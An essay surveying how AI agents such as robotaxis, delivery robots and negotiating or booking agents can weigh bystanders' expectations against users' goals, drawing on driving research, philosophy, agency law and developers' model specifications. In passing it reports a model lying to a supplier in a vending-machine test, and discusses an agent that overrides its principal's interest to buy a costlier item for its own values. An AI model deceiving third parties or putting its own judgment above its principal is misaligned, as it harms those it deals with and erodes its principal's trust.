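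In *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024) asked ten people to imagine that an agent was selling a used camera for them, and showed them transcripts in which it had negotiated badly. Most said they would tell buyers that a bot was handling the sale. Two disagreed because they feared that buyers would find and exploit its weaknesses. The sample was small, and all ten worked in jobs such as research and software engineering, but the two had a point, because buyers who know they are dealing with a bot know which tricks to try.

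The same people cared a lot about their reputations. One was afraid that the agent would promise something and leave her to back out of the deal. She wanted it to admit when it didn't know something, and she preferred that buyers find the camera better than expected rather than worse. Her interests and the buyer's coincide here, because a seller whose agent keeps its word will find it easier to sell the next camera.

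A buyer can reasonably expect such an agent to follow the marketplace's rules, describe the scratches on the camera accurately and honour the price it offers, but not to reveal the lowest price its user would accept or whether it will drop the price tomorrow. Similarly, the pension fund's agent owes other traders real orders and working safety limits, but it doesn't have to disclose its plans for Friday. If the buyer asks directly for the lowest price, the camera agent can decline to answer, but it must not invent a rival bid of $300, just as Claude Opus 5.5 shouldn't have lied to a supplier in the vending-machine test about what it was paying for soda.

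## Which expectations deserve conformity?

The buyer of the second-hand camera may be as sure that the agent will drop its price tomorrow as she is that it will honour today's offer, and she could lose money by relying on either belief. But only the second gives her a claim, so whether the agent should do what she expects depends on more than how sure she is and how much she could lose. The most developed account of what else matters comes from driving.

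### Drivership

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues define good driving, or Drivership, as what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do. Besides Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations, they describe *furtherance expectations*, which are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve the roads for everyone.

Suppose two cars have a minor collision on a freeway. From experience, people might expect one driver to flee and the other to stay where the cars hit, but they think both ought to pull onto the shoulder. Some researchers and police think both should take the next exit and stop there, because this clears the road and makes a second crash less likely. This last belief is a furtherance expectation, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues think it is already becoming a normative one.

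Drivership also excludes expectations that nobody could meet. In 2021, the average passenger car needed 132 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, and a later record-setting sports car needed 86. Expecting a car to stop within 75 feet is therefore unreasonable, but Fraade-Blanar and colleagues count 125 feet as feasible. The average car needs more distance than that, so "feasible" seems to mean what good technology can do, not what most cars do now.

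Within those limits, they base Drivership on normative expectations that society widely shares. Empirical expectations would make a lax standard, since drivers often break rules. A standard of perfect rule-following could penalise a car that crosses a line to avoid a crash or to obey a police officer. Shared norms also have some claim to fairness, because the same person may drive, walk and cycle in one day. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues compare this with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. The comparison is imperfect, because children and some adults can't drive, and drivers outnumber them in many places.

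It is also unclear which norms qualify. A footnote limits Drivership to norms that most of the population follows. Keeping to the speed limit may fail that test on many freeways, yet the same paper uses it as an example of a normative expectation. Some norms haven't settled. In one survey the paper cites, 19% of people thought talking on a hands-free phone while driving was dangerous, but 42% supported a law against it. Other norms could do harm. If insurers charged more to drivers who brake hard, people might come to think that good drivers don't brake hard, although doing so is a common way to avoid a crash.

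Most of the authors work for Waymo, and Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* presents the framework as the company's own research. Under Drivership, a serious collision can still count as a reasonable risk if the car drove as it should have, so whoever decides what society expects also helps decide which crashes count against Waymo. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want the public and policymakers to take part in settling these norms, which would help, but they don't propose a procedure.

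### The careful and competent driver

Britain is settling a similar standard through Parliament. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses have approved the statement. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the same phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. Under British law, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and "expected" there plainly means what drivers ought to do.

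The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) has ten principles. The fifth is that self-driving vehicles should behave predictably, which includes acting "in a way other road users understand" and signalling their intentions clearly. Predictability to bystanders is therefore a separate requirement from handling hazards or obeying the law. Under the tenth, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. The department also accepts that automated vehicles may sometimes "look and feel different to a human" when they drive, so it isn't asking them to imitate human drivers.

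The first principle is to obey traffic law, including speed limits, which can conflict with the fifth when everyone else is speeding. The draft doesn't rank the two, but the Act favours obeying the law. It requires a vehicle to be able to drive legally as well as safely, and defines driving legally as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government can suspend an authorisation after a single infraction.

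Members of the public in six workshops moderately supported the standard but often found it ambiguous. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more demanding one. The latest consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

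Drivership and the British standard both start from what people think drivers ought to do. Neither explains why an agent should care what people think it ought to do, or how it should treat expectations outside traffic, where no statute lists them. Philosophers have offered at least two answers.

### Conventions that help everyone

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) analyses regularities such as driving on the left. Like Bicchieri's conventions, these are in everyone's interest to follow once others do. Lewis also requires that people expect each other to follow the regularity and that a different one would have worked too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us".

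Suppose nine in ten people in a hospital corridor keep to the right. A delivery robot that keeps right meets someone head-on in one out of ten encounters, compared with nine out of ten for a robot that keeps left. The robot's user wants the delivery to arrive and the people in the corridor want to get past, so keeping right suits everyone. This is true even though keeping left would work just as well if most people did it.

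This is a strong reason to conform, but only where people want compatible things, and the robotaxi's passenger and the oncoming driver don't. Lewis's account also leaves out people who aren't party to the arrangement. Two shops that keep prices high by matching each other's cuts are in much the same position as people keeping right in a corridor, but their arrangement harms their customers.

### Expectations that somebody created

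T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a reason that doesn't depend on shared interests. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He derives several principles about leading other people to expect something, and some demand more than others.

One of Scanlon's principles forbids a kind of manipulation. Roughly, you may not get someone to do something by leading her to expect something in return that you don't intend to do, if you can foresee that she will lose significantly as a result (Lee reproduces the text in *Scanlon's Principle M*). The agent that booked twelve restaurants and cancelled eleven comes close to breaking this principle. A restaurant that allows free cancellation has accepted some risk of cancellations, but probably not from a customer who never meant to keep most of the bookings it made.

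Another principle requires people to take care not to create false expectations that others will lose by relying on. A third requires anyone who has already created such an expectation, deliberately or through carelessness, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Only Scanlon's principle about promises requires doing what the other person expects. The course notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) point out that the other principles let a person give a warning or pay compensation instead. So someone can owe a bystander a warning or compensation without having to do what she expects.

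This fits the change in Waymo's driving style fairly well. The company could foresee that pedestrians would come to rely on its cars giving way. It hadn't promised that they always would, so it was free to change, but on Scanlon's view it should have taken reasonable steps to let people know before anyone stepped out in front of a car that was less likely to do so.

However, these principles apply only to expectations that the agent, or the people behind it, helped to create. The oncoming driver at the junction expects the robotaxi to wait because thousands of other drivers have waited, so her claim has to come from Scanlon's general test. If a principle let cars turn whenever the other driver could barely brake in time, she could reasonably reject it because it would put her in danger to save a passenger ten seconds. The passenger's objection to waiting is much weaker. Scanlon has people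 compare their objections one at a time, so a thousand passengers who each lose ten seconds don't together outweigh one person who might be badly hurt.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote Scanlon's test in support of Drivership, but a principle can match what society expects and still fail that test. Most drivers in a town might think that cyclists should keep out of their way by riding in the gutter, where the drains are. A cyclist could reasonably reject that principle however many people held it. A survey can therefore establish what people expect without establishing whether anyone has good grounds to object.

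### Unlawful and unjust expectations

Suppose drivers on one street hardly ever stop for people leaving a homeless hostel, although those people have the right of way at the crossing outside. A man following closely behind a robotaxi expects it to drive on as everyone else does. The people at the crossing could reasonably reject his expectation, so the robotaxi should stop for them. But he will hit it if it stops suddenly, so it should begin braking early and gently. His reliance on the custom gives him a claim to a warning, even though the custom is unjust.

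The same approach works for speeding. A robotaxi can keep to the limit, slow gradually when the limit drops, and stay out of the fast lane. Drivers behind it may be annoyed, but they have time to adjust.

Breaking the law isn't always unjust, though. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts considered a car that is taking its passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car may not cross the double yellow line. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the line. The framework drawn from the interviews allows a car to depart from strict legality when obeying would undermine important values.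 The group was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and none of them was interviewed as the cyclist. Still, the study suggests that an agent can't treat every unlawful expectation as illegitimate. It has to ask whom the law protects in that situation. A double yellow line mainly protects oncoming traffic, and the car could see none, whereas a speed limit protects pedestrians who may not be visible yet.

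### Copying the cars nearby

An agent could avoid these judgements by copying what the people around it do. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed this for cars, reasoning that human drivers often understand a situation that the software doesn't. Their simulated car maximises

usual driving reward − β × Σ (distance from the others' average ÷ variance among the others)

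The sum covers several features of movement, such as speed and direction, and several groups of cars, such as those in the same lane. β, which is 1 in the paper, sets how much copying matters. Dividing by the variance makes the car copy others strongly only when they agree.

For example, suppose four cars ahead move left by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. Their average is 1 metre and their variance is about 0.007, so the penalty for staying straight is about 150. If the four had moved by −1, 0, 2 and 3 metres, the average would still be 1, but the variance would be 3.3 and the penalty only 0.3.

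In simulation, the car swerved with other cars around a stalled vehicle it couldn't see, and moved over for an ambulance without a rule about ambulances. It also sped up when everyone else was speeding, though it never quite reached their speed. When three cars ahead left the highway, it followed them and took its passenger the wrong way.

Landolfi and Dragan count the speeding as a success and the wrong exit as a failure, but the formula treats them alike because it measures only whether other drivers agree. When drivers swerve around something, their agreement is evidence of a fact about the road, and copying them is sensible regardless of what anyone expects. When they speed, their agreement is evidence of a custom, which may be bad. When they take the same exit, their agreement may be a coincidence. Variance alone doesn't distinguish these cases, though a person usually can.

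Agreement among the cars ahead is also poor evidence if they run the same software. If three robotaxis misread a row of cones and enter a closed lane, a fourth that copies them treats one mistake as three independent judgements. The method would also be harder to use on real roads than in simulation, where the car knew exactly where every other car was. Landolfi and Dragan leave open how to choose β, and they acknowledge that with enough features there will always be something to follow.

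Participants watched videos of the copying car and an ordinary one in these situations. They preferred the copying car overall, and some called it "predictable". This held even in a second study that left out the stalled vehicle, which the ordinary car had hit. In that study, 83% would rather ride in the copying car and 91% would rather share the road with it. The reported statistics imply that each study had only about a dozen participants, so those percentages probably represent ten and eleven people. One participant wanted to share the road with the copying car but ride in the ordinary one, preferring conformity as a bystander but not as a user.

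### When observers disagree

Copying also fails when people don't agree on a norm. A cut-in that seems aggressive in one region may be an ordinary lane change in another, and drivers on the same freeway disagree about how fast to go. Drivership applies only where one norm is dominant, so it offers little guidance here.

When bystanders' expectations conflict, an agent should consider what each person has at stake, not only how many people hold each expectation. Suppose ten people are near a delivery robot at a kerb. Nine expect it to cross and plan to walk behind it. The tenth, who is blind, expects it to stop and has already stepped in front of it. The robot should stop, because crossing would hit him and stopping would delay the others by only a second each.

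When the stakes are roughly equal, signaling a choice clearly may matter more than which choice the agent makes, as the hallway experiment suggested. The signal only helps if people can see it and have time to act on it.

### Mistaking a machine for a person

Some expectations exist only because people assume that an agent is human or works like one. For example, the landlord believes that somebody took trouble over an enquiry. The effort of writing used to limit the number of careless enquiries she received. If an agent removes that limit, correcting her belief isn't enough, because she would still have 80 enquiries to read even if she knew they took little effort to send. In this case, the agent has good reason to behave as a person with limited time would, and contact only the landlords whose flats its user might really take.

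Other assumptions protect nothing. If a pedestrian thinks a robotaxi has stopped halfway down a street because its driver is lost, nobody needs to preserve that belief. An intermediate case is a driver who thinks a car has detected her because it slowed down. If it slowed for some other reason and its sensors haven't detected her, her mistake could be fatal. The software can't correct her belief if it hasn't detected her, so designers have to avoid movements that people commonly misread in this way.

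### Customs that a better agent might change

Agents that always conform could also preserve customs that nobody would choose. In the freeway collision, suppose each driver loses 10 minutes if both stop on the shoulder and 4 if both take the exit. If they stop in different places, each loses 30, because each thinks the other has fled and calls the police. If only 5% of drivers would take the exit, a robotaxi loses an average of 11 minutes by stopping on the shoulder and 28.7 by exiting. It should therefore stop on the shoulder, and so should every other driver, although everyone would be better off if they all exited. Exiting becomes the better choice only once more than about 43% of drivers do it.

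A robotaxi can't change this by simply driving on to the next exit, because the other driver would think it was a hit-and-run. But it could use its loudspeaker to ask the other driver to follow it there, and stop on the shoulder if she refused. It would then never lose more than 10 minutes, and if six in ten drivers agreed, it would lose 6.4 minutes on average.

A company with thousands of cars could change a custom like this one, for better or worse. It might sincerely believe that a driving style that suits its passengers is better for everybody. Public campaigns have changed driving habits before, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues mention the American ones that made seat belts normal. But those campaigns announced what they wanted people to do, so opponents could argue with them. Opponents don't get that chance when a software update gradually makes every car in a fleet more assertive.

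### Can people learn to expect something else?

All of this would matter less if people quickly learned what machines do. An agent could then behave however its designers liked, as long as it was consistent. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested this with HERB, the robot that different people had expected to move in different ways.

Twenty-five people imagined how HERB would reach for a bottle, then chose which of three videos showed the motion they had expected. One video showed HERB's real motion, and people chose it 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then watched HERB reach for the bottle in 13 positions on the table, with instructions to learn how it moved. When they took the test again, they chose the real motion 77% of the time. They were right 84% of the time for positions they had just watched, but did no better than before for two new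 positions at the edge of the table.

The researchers repeated the test with a less natural motion, in which the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. When HERB's more natural motion was also among the videos, slightly more people still chose that one. Showing people 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 didn't improve accuracy, and those who saw 29 did worse, perhaps by chance.

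Learning how a robot moves may also make people less safe around it. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought was safe while it reached for the bottle. After watching videos of its motion, they stood about 7 inches closer on average, and half of them were then too close. The increase in the number standing too close fell just short of statistical significance. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it stops people trusting a robot too much.

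These conditions made learning easier than it would be on the street. The sessions took about 50 minutes, the robot did one task, and taking the test beforehand may have shown people what to look for. A pedestrian sees a robotaxi for a few seconds while thinking about something else, and the next software update may change how it drives. But people who live near robotaxis see them every day for years, which no experiment has matched. Better teaching might also help. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) describes the HERB training as partly just repetition, and argues that people also need to see examples of what a robot does not do. For now, the results suggest that people can learn a machine's habits if those habits are fairly close to what they already expected, which is little reason to design strange ones.

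Labelling machines might speed this up, but a label only helps people choose which of their existing beliefs to apply. Suppose human drivers stop at a certain line 80% of the time, robotaxis always stop there, and one car in ten is a robotaxi. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart should give any car an 82% chance of stopping, so her surprise when a robotaxi stops is 0.29 bits. If a label identifies the robotaxi and she knows that robotaxis always stop there, her surprise is zero. But if she has read that robotaxis are erratic and gives it a 50% chance of stopping, her surprise is one bit, so the label has made the car less predictable to her.

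The Dutch men who accepted smaller gaps in front of a car marked "Self-driving" may instead have expected too much from it. A single label would also cover cars from different companies that drive quite differently. A signal that shows what a vehicle is about to do, as the fifth British principle requires, avoids these difficulties because people can use the signal without knowing anything about the machine.

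### Reliance, stakes, legitimacy and notice

These arguments support asking four questions about an expectation. Has the bystander relied on it? How much would she lose if it proved false? Could anyone it affects reasonably reject it? Can the agent correct it in time for her to change her plans? Who created the expectation also matters, because a company that taught people to count on something is more responsible for what happens when it stops. The table applies the four questions to some earlier cases.

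| Expectation | Reliance and stakes | Could someone reasonably reject it? | Is there time for notice? | What the agent owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming driver expects a robotaxi to wait | She hasn't slowed down and could crash | No | No | To wait |
| A driver expects the robotaxi ahead to speed | He is following closely | Yes, pedestrians could | Yes, if it slows gradually | A warning |
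| A landlord expects that an enquiry took some effort | Ten minutes on each reply | No | Yes | Restraint, or telling her how many it sent |
| Rival traders expect a fund to sell on Friday | Possibly a lot of money | Yes, the fund could | Yes | No false signals |
| A man at a window expects a robotaxi to keep moving | None | No | No | Nothing |

The tests can conflict when disappointing an illegitimate expectation would be dangerous. If the driver tailgating a robotaxi is so close that even gentle braking would cause a crash, the car may have to keep its speed for a few seconds, provided nobody is in its path. His expectation is still illegitimate, but the car should avoid hurting him, and it can slow down to the speed limit once he has room to stop.

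## How should conformity to others' expectations be weighed against the user's goals?

Suppose a robotaxi is taking a woman to a clinic on the far side of a wide street. It can pull into a marked bay and leave her to cross at the lights, squeeze into a gap between parked cars nearer the crossing, or make a U-turn and stop at the clinic's door. All three are legal. The table shows how much each option is worth to her, how likely bystanders think it is, and how much it would surprise them.

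| | A: marked bay | B: gap between cars | C: U-turn to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the passenger | $10 | $12 | $15 |
| Probability that people nearby give it | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| Their surprise if it happens | 0.42 bits | 2.06 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Worth minus $0.50 per bit | $9.79 | $10.97 | $11.68 |
| Worth minus $1.00 per bit | $9.58 | $9.94 | $8.36 |
| Worth minus $1.50 per bit | $9.38 | $8.91 | $5.03 |

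A designer could give the robotaxi any of four rules. Under a *user-first rule*, it does whatever is worth most to the passenger within the law, so it makes the U-turn.

Under a *surprise penalty*, it subtracts a fixed amount, λ, for each bit of surprise:

score = worth to the user − λ × surprise

The last three rows of the table show the scores for three values of λ. The robotaxi makes the U-turn if λ is below about $0.65, takes the gap if it is between $0.65 and about $1.22, and uses the bay if it is higher.

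A *surprise limit* of 3 bits forbids any action that people thought had less than a one-in-eight chance. That rules out the U-turn, so the robotaxi takes the gap, which is worth more than the bay.

Under a *reliance rule*, the robotaxi subtracts only what people lose because they acted on their expectation. If the only witness is a man at a bus stop, nobody loses anything, so the robotaxi makes the U-turn. But if a cyclist is riding close behind and relying on the robotaxi not to turn across the road, the U-turn would force her to brake hard, which would be as bad for her as losing $20. The other two options wouldn't harm her. The U-turn now scores −$5, so the robotaxi takes the gap.

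### Where each rule goes wrong

The user-first rule protects bystanders only as far as the law does. Traffic law probably forbids a U-turn just in front of a cyclist, so the rule would protect her. But booking tables at twelve restaurants and canceling eleven is legal, and an agent following this rule would do it for its user.

The surprise penalty is the same for the man at the bus stop and the cyclist, because the U-turn surprises each by 6.64 bits. At $1 per bit, the passenger gives up $3 to spare the man a surprise he might have enjoyed. The penalty also favours users who care more about money or time. If another passenger valued the three options at $100, $120 and $150, she would get her U-turn at the same λ.

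The surprise limit applies however much the user would gain by exceeding it, but this also makes it too rigid. It would forbid the U-turn even if the passenger were having a heart attack. In an unfamiliar situation, it might forbid every action. If people think ten actions are equally likely, each would surprise them by 3.3 bits, so a limit below that would rule out all ten.

What the limit forbids also depends on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose there are two gaps between the parked cars, and people think the robotaxi is equally likely to take either. Each gap now has a probability of 12% and a surprise of 3.06 bits, so a 3-bit limit forbids both, although nobody on the street cares which one it takes. A designer can avoid this by grouping actions that bystanders would respond to in the same way, but that requires knowing how they would respond.

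The reliance rule requires the most knowledge. Suppose a van blocks the robotaxi's view, and the robotaxi estimates a 5% chance that a cyclist is behind it. If she is there, the U-turn could injure her, which counts as a $200 loss. The expected loss is $10, so the U-turn scores $5 and the robotaxi takes the gap. It would make the U-turn only if its estimate were below 1.5%, so a fairly small error could lead it to make a dangerous U-turn.

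### Courtesy as a cost

Researchers on automated driving have dealt with a related problem by adding the burden on other drivers to a car's own cost function. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) responded to a side effect of interaction-aware controllers, which had started to cut drivers off and inch forward at junctions to go first.

Their car minimises

its own cost + λ_c × inconvenience

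where λ_c sets how much courtesy matters, and

inconvenience = max(0, the other driver's cost − her cost in an alternative situation)

The car receives a penalty for making her worse off than in the alternative, but no reward for making her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this partly with the psychological finding that people care more about losses than gains. They also wanted to avoid penalizing the car for inconvenience it hadn't caused, which might have made it too timid.

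Researchers tried three baselines for measuring how much a robotaxi inconveniences another driver: the car is absent, it does everything it can to help her, or it carries on as it was. Suppose she wants to turn right out of a side road as the robotaxi approaches from her left. She could go at once if it were absent or trying to help, but would have to wait four seconds if it carried on. By going first, the robotaxi therefore delays her by four seconds relative to the first two baselines, but not relative to the third. In the researchers' simulation of this situation, the car gave way under the first two baselines and went first under the third.

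In other simulations, a more courteous car left a bigger gap when it merged, or waited and merged behind the other driver. In one, an obstacle blocked the car's lane while a human driver approached in the only free one. With a high enough λ_c, the car backed up to block a third car behind it, so that the human could get through undisturbed. Its courtesy applied only to that driver, so the third car's delay didn't count.

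Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive this way, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian freeway. They fitted two models to 100 of these, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used both to reproduce the other 53. The model with the courtesy term produced paths closer to what the drivers had done. This is decent evidence that drivers consider each other, though the model without the term was simple, and the term may have made up for something else it lacked.

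Courtesy in this sense is about other people's welfare, so the car can surprise a driver as long as her costs don't rise. Her expectations would matter if the designer compared her costs with what they would have been had the car done what she expected. "Inconvenience" would then be close to the loss in the reliance rule. None of the three alternatives is defined quite this way, although in one of them the car carries on as it was, which is often what a driver expects.

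The paper finds no good way to set λ_c, the weight the car gives to courtesy. A designer can learn it from human drivers, but people may not want automated cars to be only as courteous as humans are. The paper suggests setting it higher when the car has no passengers, but this leaves open how to weigh courtesy against a passenger's goals.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) instead defines courtesy as not disrupting another driver's original plan. It compares the probabilities of what she would do with the car present and with it absent:

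courtesy = exp(−D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of braking if the car isn't there and a 50% chance if it merges in front of her. D is then 0.37 and courtesy is 0.69. A courtesy of 1 would mean that the car had changed nothing. This is closer to protecting people's plans, but it still measures how much the car changes what she does, not whether she expected the change.

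### Social value orientation

Psychologists use *social value orientation*, or SVO, to describe how much weight a person gives to someone else's rewards compared with her own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to cars. They express it as an angle, φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

A person with an angle of 0° is an egoist who considers only her own reward. At 45° she weighs her own and the other person's reward equally, and at 90° she considers only the other person's. A negative angle means she gains from the other person's loss.

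Suppose a robotaxi gains 10 points by turning left now, and the oncoming driver loses 12 because she has to brake. The robotaxi multiplies its gain by the cosine of an angle and her loss by the sine. At 30° the turn has a utility of 8.7 − 6, or 2.7, so the robotaxi turns. Above about 40° the utility is negative, so it waits.

Schwarting and colleagues used the formula mainly to predict human drivers. Their software tracked a driver's motion, estimated the angle that best explained it, and predicted what the driver would do next. They tested it on 92 recorded merges on a Los Angeles freeway, against a baseline in which each driver treated the others as moving obstacles. Modeling drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the prediction error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each encounter reduced it by 18%, and continually updating the angle reduced it by 25%.

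"Social behavior for autonomous vehicles" defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably to others, but its formula includes no term for anyone's expectations. It argues that people expect cars to drive as humans do, so a car should be predictable if it has learned human rewards and weighs others' interests against its own as a human would. The study didn't test whether people found the car predictable. Its 25% figure measures how well the car predicts people, which the simulated motorway study showed to be different from how well people predict the car.

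Schwarting and colleagues' findings also show how predictability can conflict with other drivers' welfare. Merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others, and the researchers suggest that an automated car might become more competitive when it merges, which would bring it closer to what other drivers expect. But they also suggest that a cooperative car may be desirable because cooperative people are fairer and more considerate.

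The angle can also be "specified as user input". A passenger in a hurry could then set it to 0°, much as a Tesla driver selects the Mad Max setting.

Most later work still weighs welfare. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews uses of SVO at roundabouts, at junctions without traffic lights and in encounters with pedestrians. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies SVO to congestion at a bottleneck, where each vehicle weighs its own delay against the burden it places on everyone else.

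### Separating predictability from concern for others

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, measured predictability and social value orientation (SVO) separately. They had 96 people play a simple computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian's speed and another controlled a car's. Each player started with 50 points, lost some by speeding up or slowing down, and earned 50 for crossing first. If they collided, the driver lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150.

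In the 3,456 encounters between people, the players did best when it was clear early on who would go first, when one player took priority while the other deferred, and when the closer or faster player usually went first. The researchers used entropy, the average surprise of an uncertain outcome, to measure how clear it was early on who would go first. If the pedestrian going first, the car going first and a collision are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If their chances are 90%, 8% and 2% respectively, it falls to 0.54 bits.

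They then described these conditions in the instructions to five language models. A small, fast program, trained to copy one of the models, played against people in real time. Together, the program and its human partner scored 43% higher than two humans did. The human partners averaged 68 points, more than they did with any other version, so the program didn't raise the combined score by lowering theirs.

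The researchers also added the conditions one at a time to see whether each mattered. Adding any one lowered the estimated risk of a collision, and adding all three lowered it most. This is some of the most direct evidence that predictability contributes something that concern for others doesn't, but it is fairly weak because the models in this test faced recordings of people, who couldn't react to them. In the live games, a version told simply to put avoiding collisions first had a combined score only about a tenth lower.

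"Predictability" here also means that the outcome is clear, which differs from matching what people expected beforehand. The car that never yielded at the New York junction would probably have scored well on clarity, even though people disliked it.

### What the law of agency adds

Under US law, a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, has a duty of loyalty. Everything the person does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. If you send someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he can't keep the difference.

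Riedl and Desai apply this duty of loyalty to an AI agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two identical ones and picks the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty. A human agent who did this would be disloyal, even with admirable motives. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi that costs its passenger $3 to avoid surprising a man at a bus stop looks disloyal. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except when an action would break the law, which is essentially the user-first rule.

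However, an agent's authority covers what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has said, so it can be loyal without carrying out an instruction in whatever way scores best. Desai and Riedl imagine a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant can probably choose a courier that charges $150 over one that charges $75, because a reasonable person might do so under the circumstances. But few people who ask for a good dinner on Saturday would want twelve tables, so an agent that books one or two is following the instruction properly and isn't putting the restaurants' interests ahead of its user's.

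The law also requires agents to take the care that others normally take in similar circumstances, and to avoid conduct that could damage the principal's business. Both duties give an agent reasons to consider what outsiders expect. But the agent owes these duties to the principal, so they don't help a bystander whose disappointment would never affect the user.

A principal can't authorise an agent to break the law, and may also have to honour a deal that the agent had no permission to make. Suppose a company gives an employee the title of Vice President of Operations and a matching business card, but privately forbids her to sign large contracts. A supplier who signs one with her can generally hold the company to it, because the company made her appear to have the authority. A third party who loses money because an agent exceeded its authority can also sue the agent.

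These doctrines amount to a reliance rule for one kind of expectation. Desai and Riedl explain that the law needs them because nobody would want to deal with an agent if principals could keep their agents' good deals and disown the bad ones. Air Canada was liable when a chatbot on its website promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Another company's founder has voluntarily honoured prices that his software quoted by mistake.

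The law protects only some expectations in this way. The supplier has a claim because the company created the appearance of authority and could have prevented the misunderstanding. This reasoning resembles Scanlon's principles about expectations that somebody has created. A rival trader who merely guesses that a fund will sell on Friday has no such claim. Neither does the oncoming driver at the junction, who isn't making a deal with anyone and must rely on traffic law and the law of negligence instead.

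These rules are hard to apply to software because they rely on human agents' fear of being sued or losing pay. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Whoever deploys the agent can still be liable, so the threat of a lawsuit can affect how companies design it, but only if the person harmed can find the company.

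### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec. The other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also added a default about following social norms.

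Following social norms goes further than avoiding harm, which is where the stated goals of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mention people other than users. A model that follows social norms should leave beginners' tasks to beginners on a project like matplotlib, even though doing one would cause little harm. But predictability to bystanders isn't one of the five values, and norms cover only some of what people expect. A cyclist may rely on a taxi not turning round because taxis hardly ever do, yet a U-turn wouldn't necessarily break any norm.

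OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. It says models should instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users'. Bystanders aren't in that chain, so their expectations matter only where the rules or someone's instructions call for considering them.

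Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A conflict between a user's instruction and a stranger's reasonable expectation is a difficult case.

Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It also doesn't want Claude to harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf. These guidelines fit the case of the agent selling a camera quite well.

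Anthropic's constitution also sets a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. This comes closer to making predictability an aim of its own than anything in OpenAI's five values. Anthropic justifies the default, however, as a guard against unusual reasoning that turns out to be mistaken. Bystanders benefit from it, but Anthropic doesn't present it as something they are owed because they have made plans based on how they expect an agent to behave.

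### Is a separate aim necessary?

A sceptic could say that avoiding harm and obeying the law already cover everything that matters here. A careful robotaxi won't make the U-turn because it endangers the cyclist, and the man at the bus stop has nothing to complain about because it doesn't hurt him. Counting surprise as well would either duplicate the concern for the cyclist or inconvenience the passenger over something trivial.

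If an agent could work out every loss it might cause, including slow losses such as a gradual fall in drivers' trust, surprise would deserve no extra weight.

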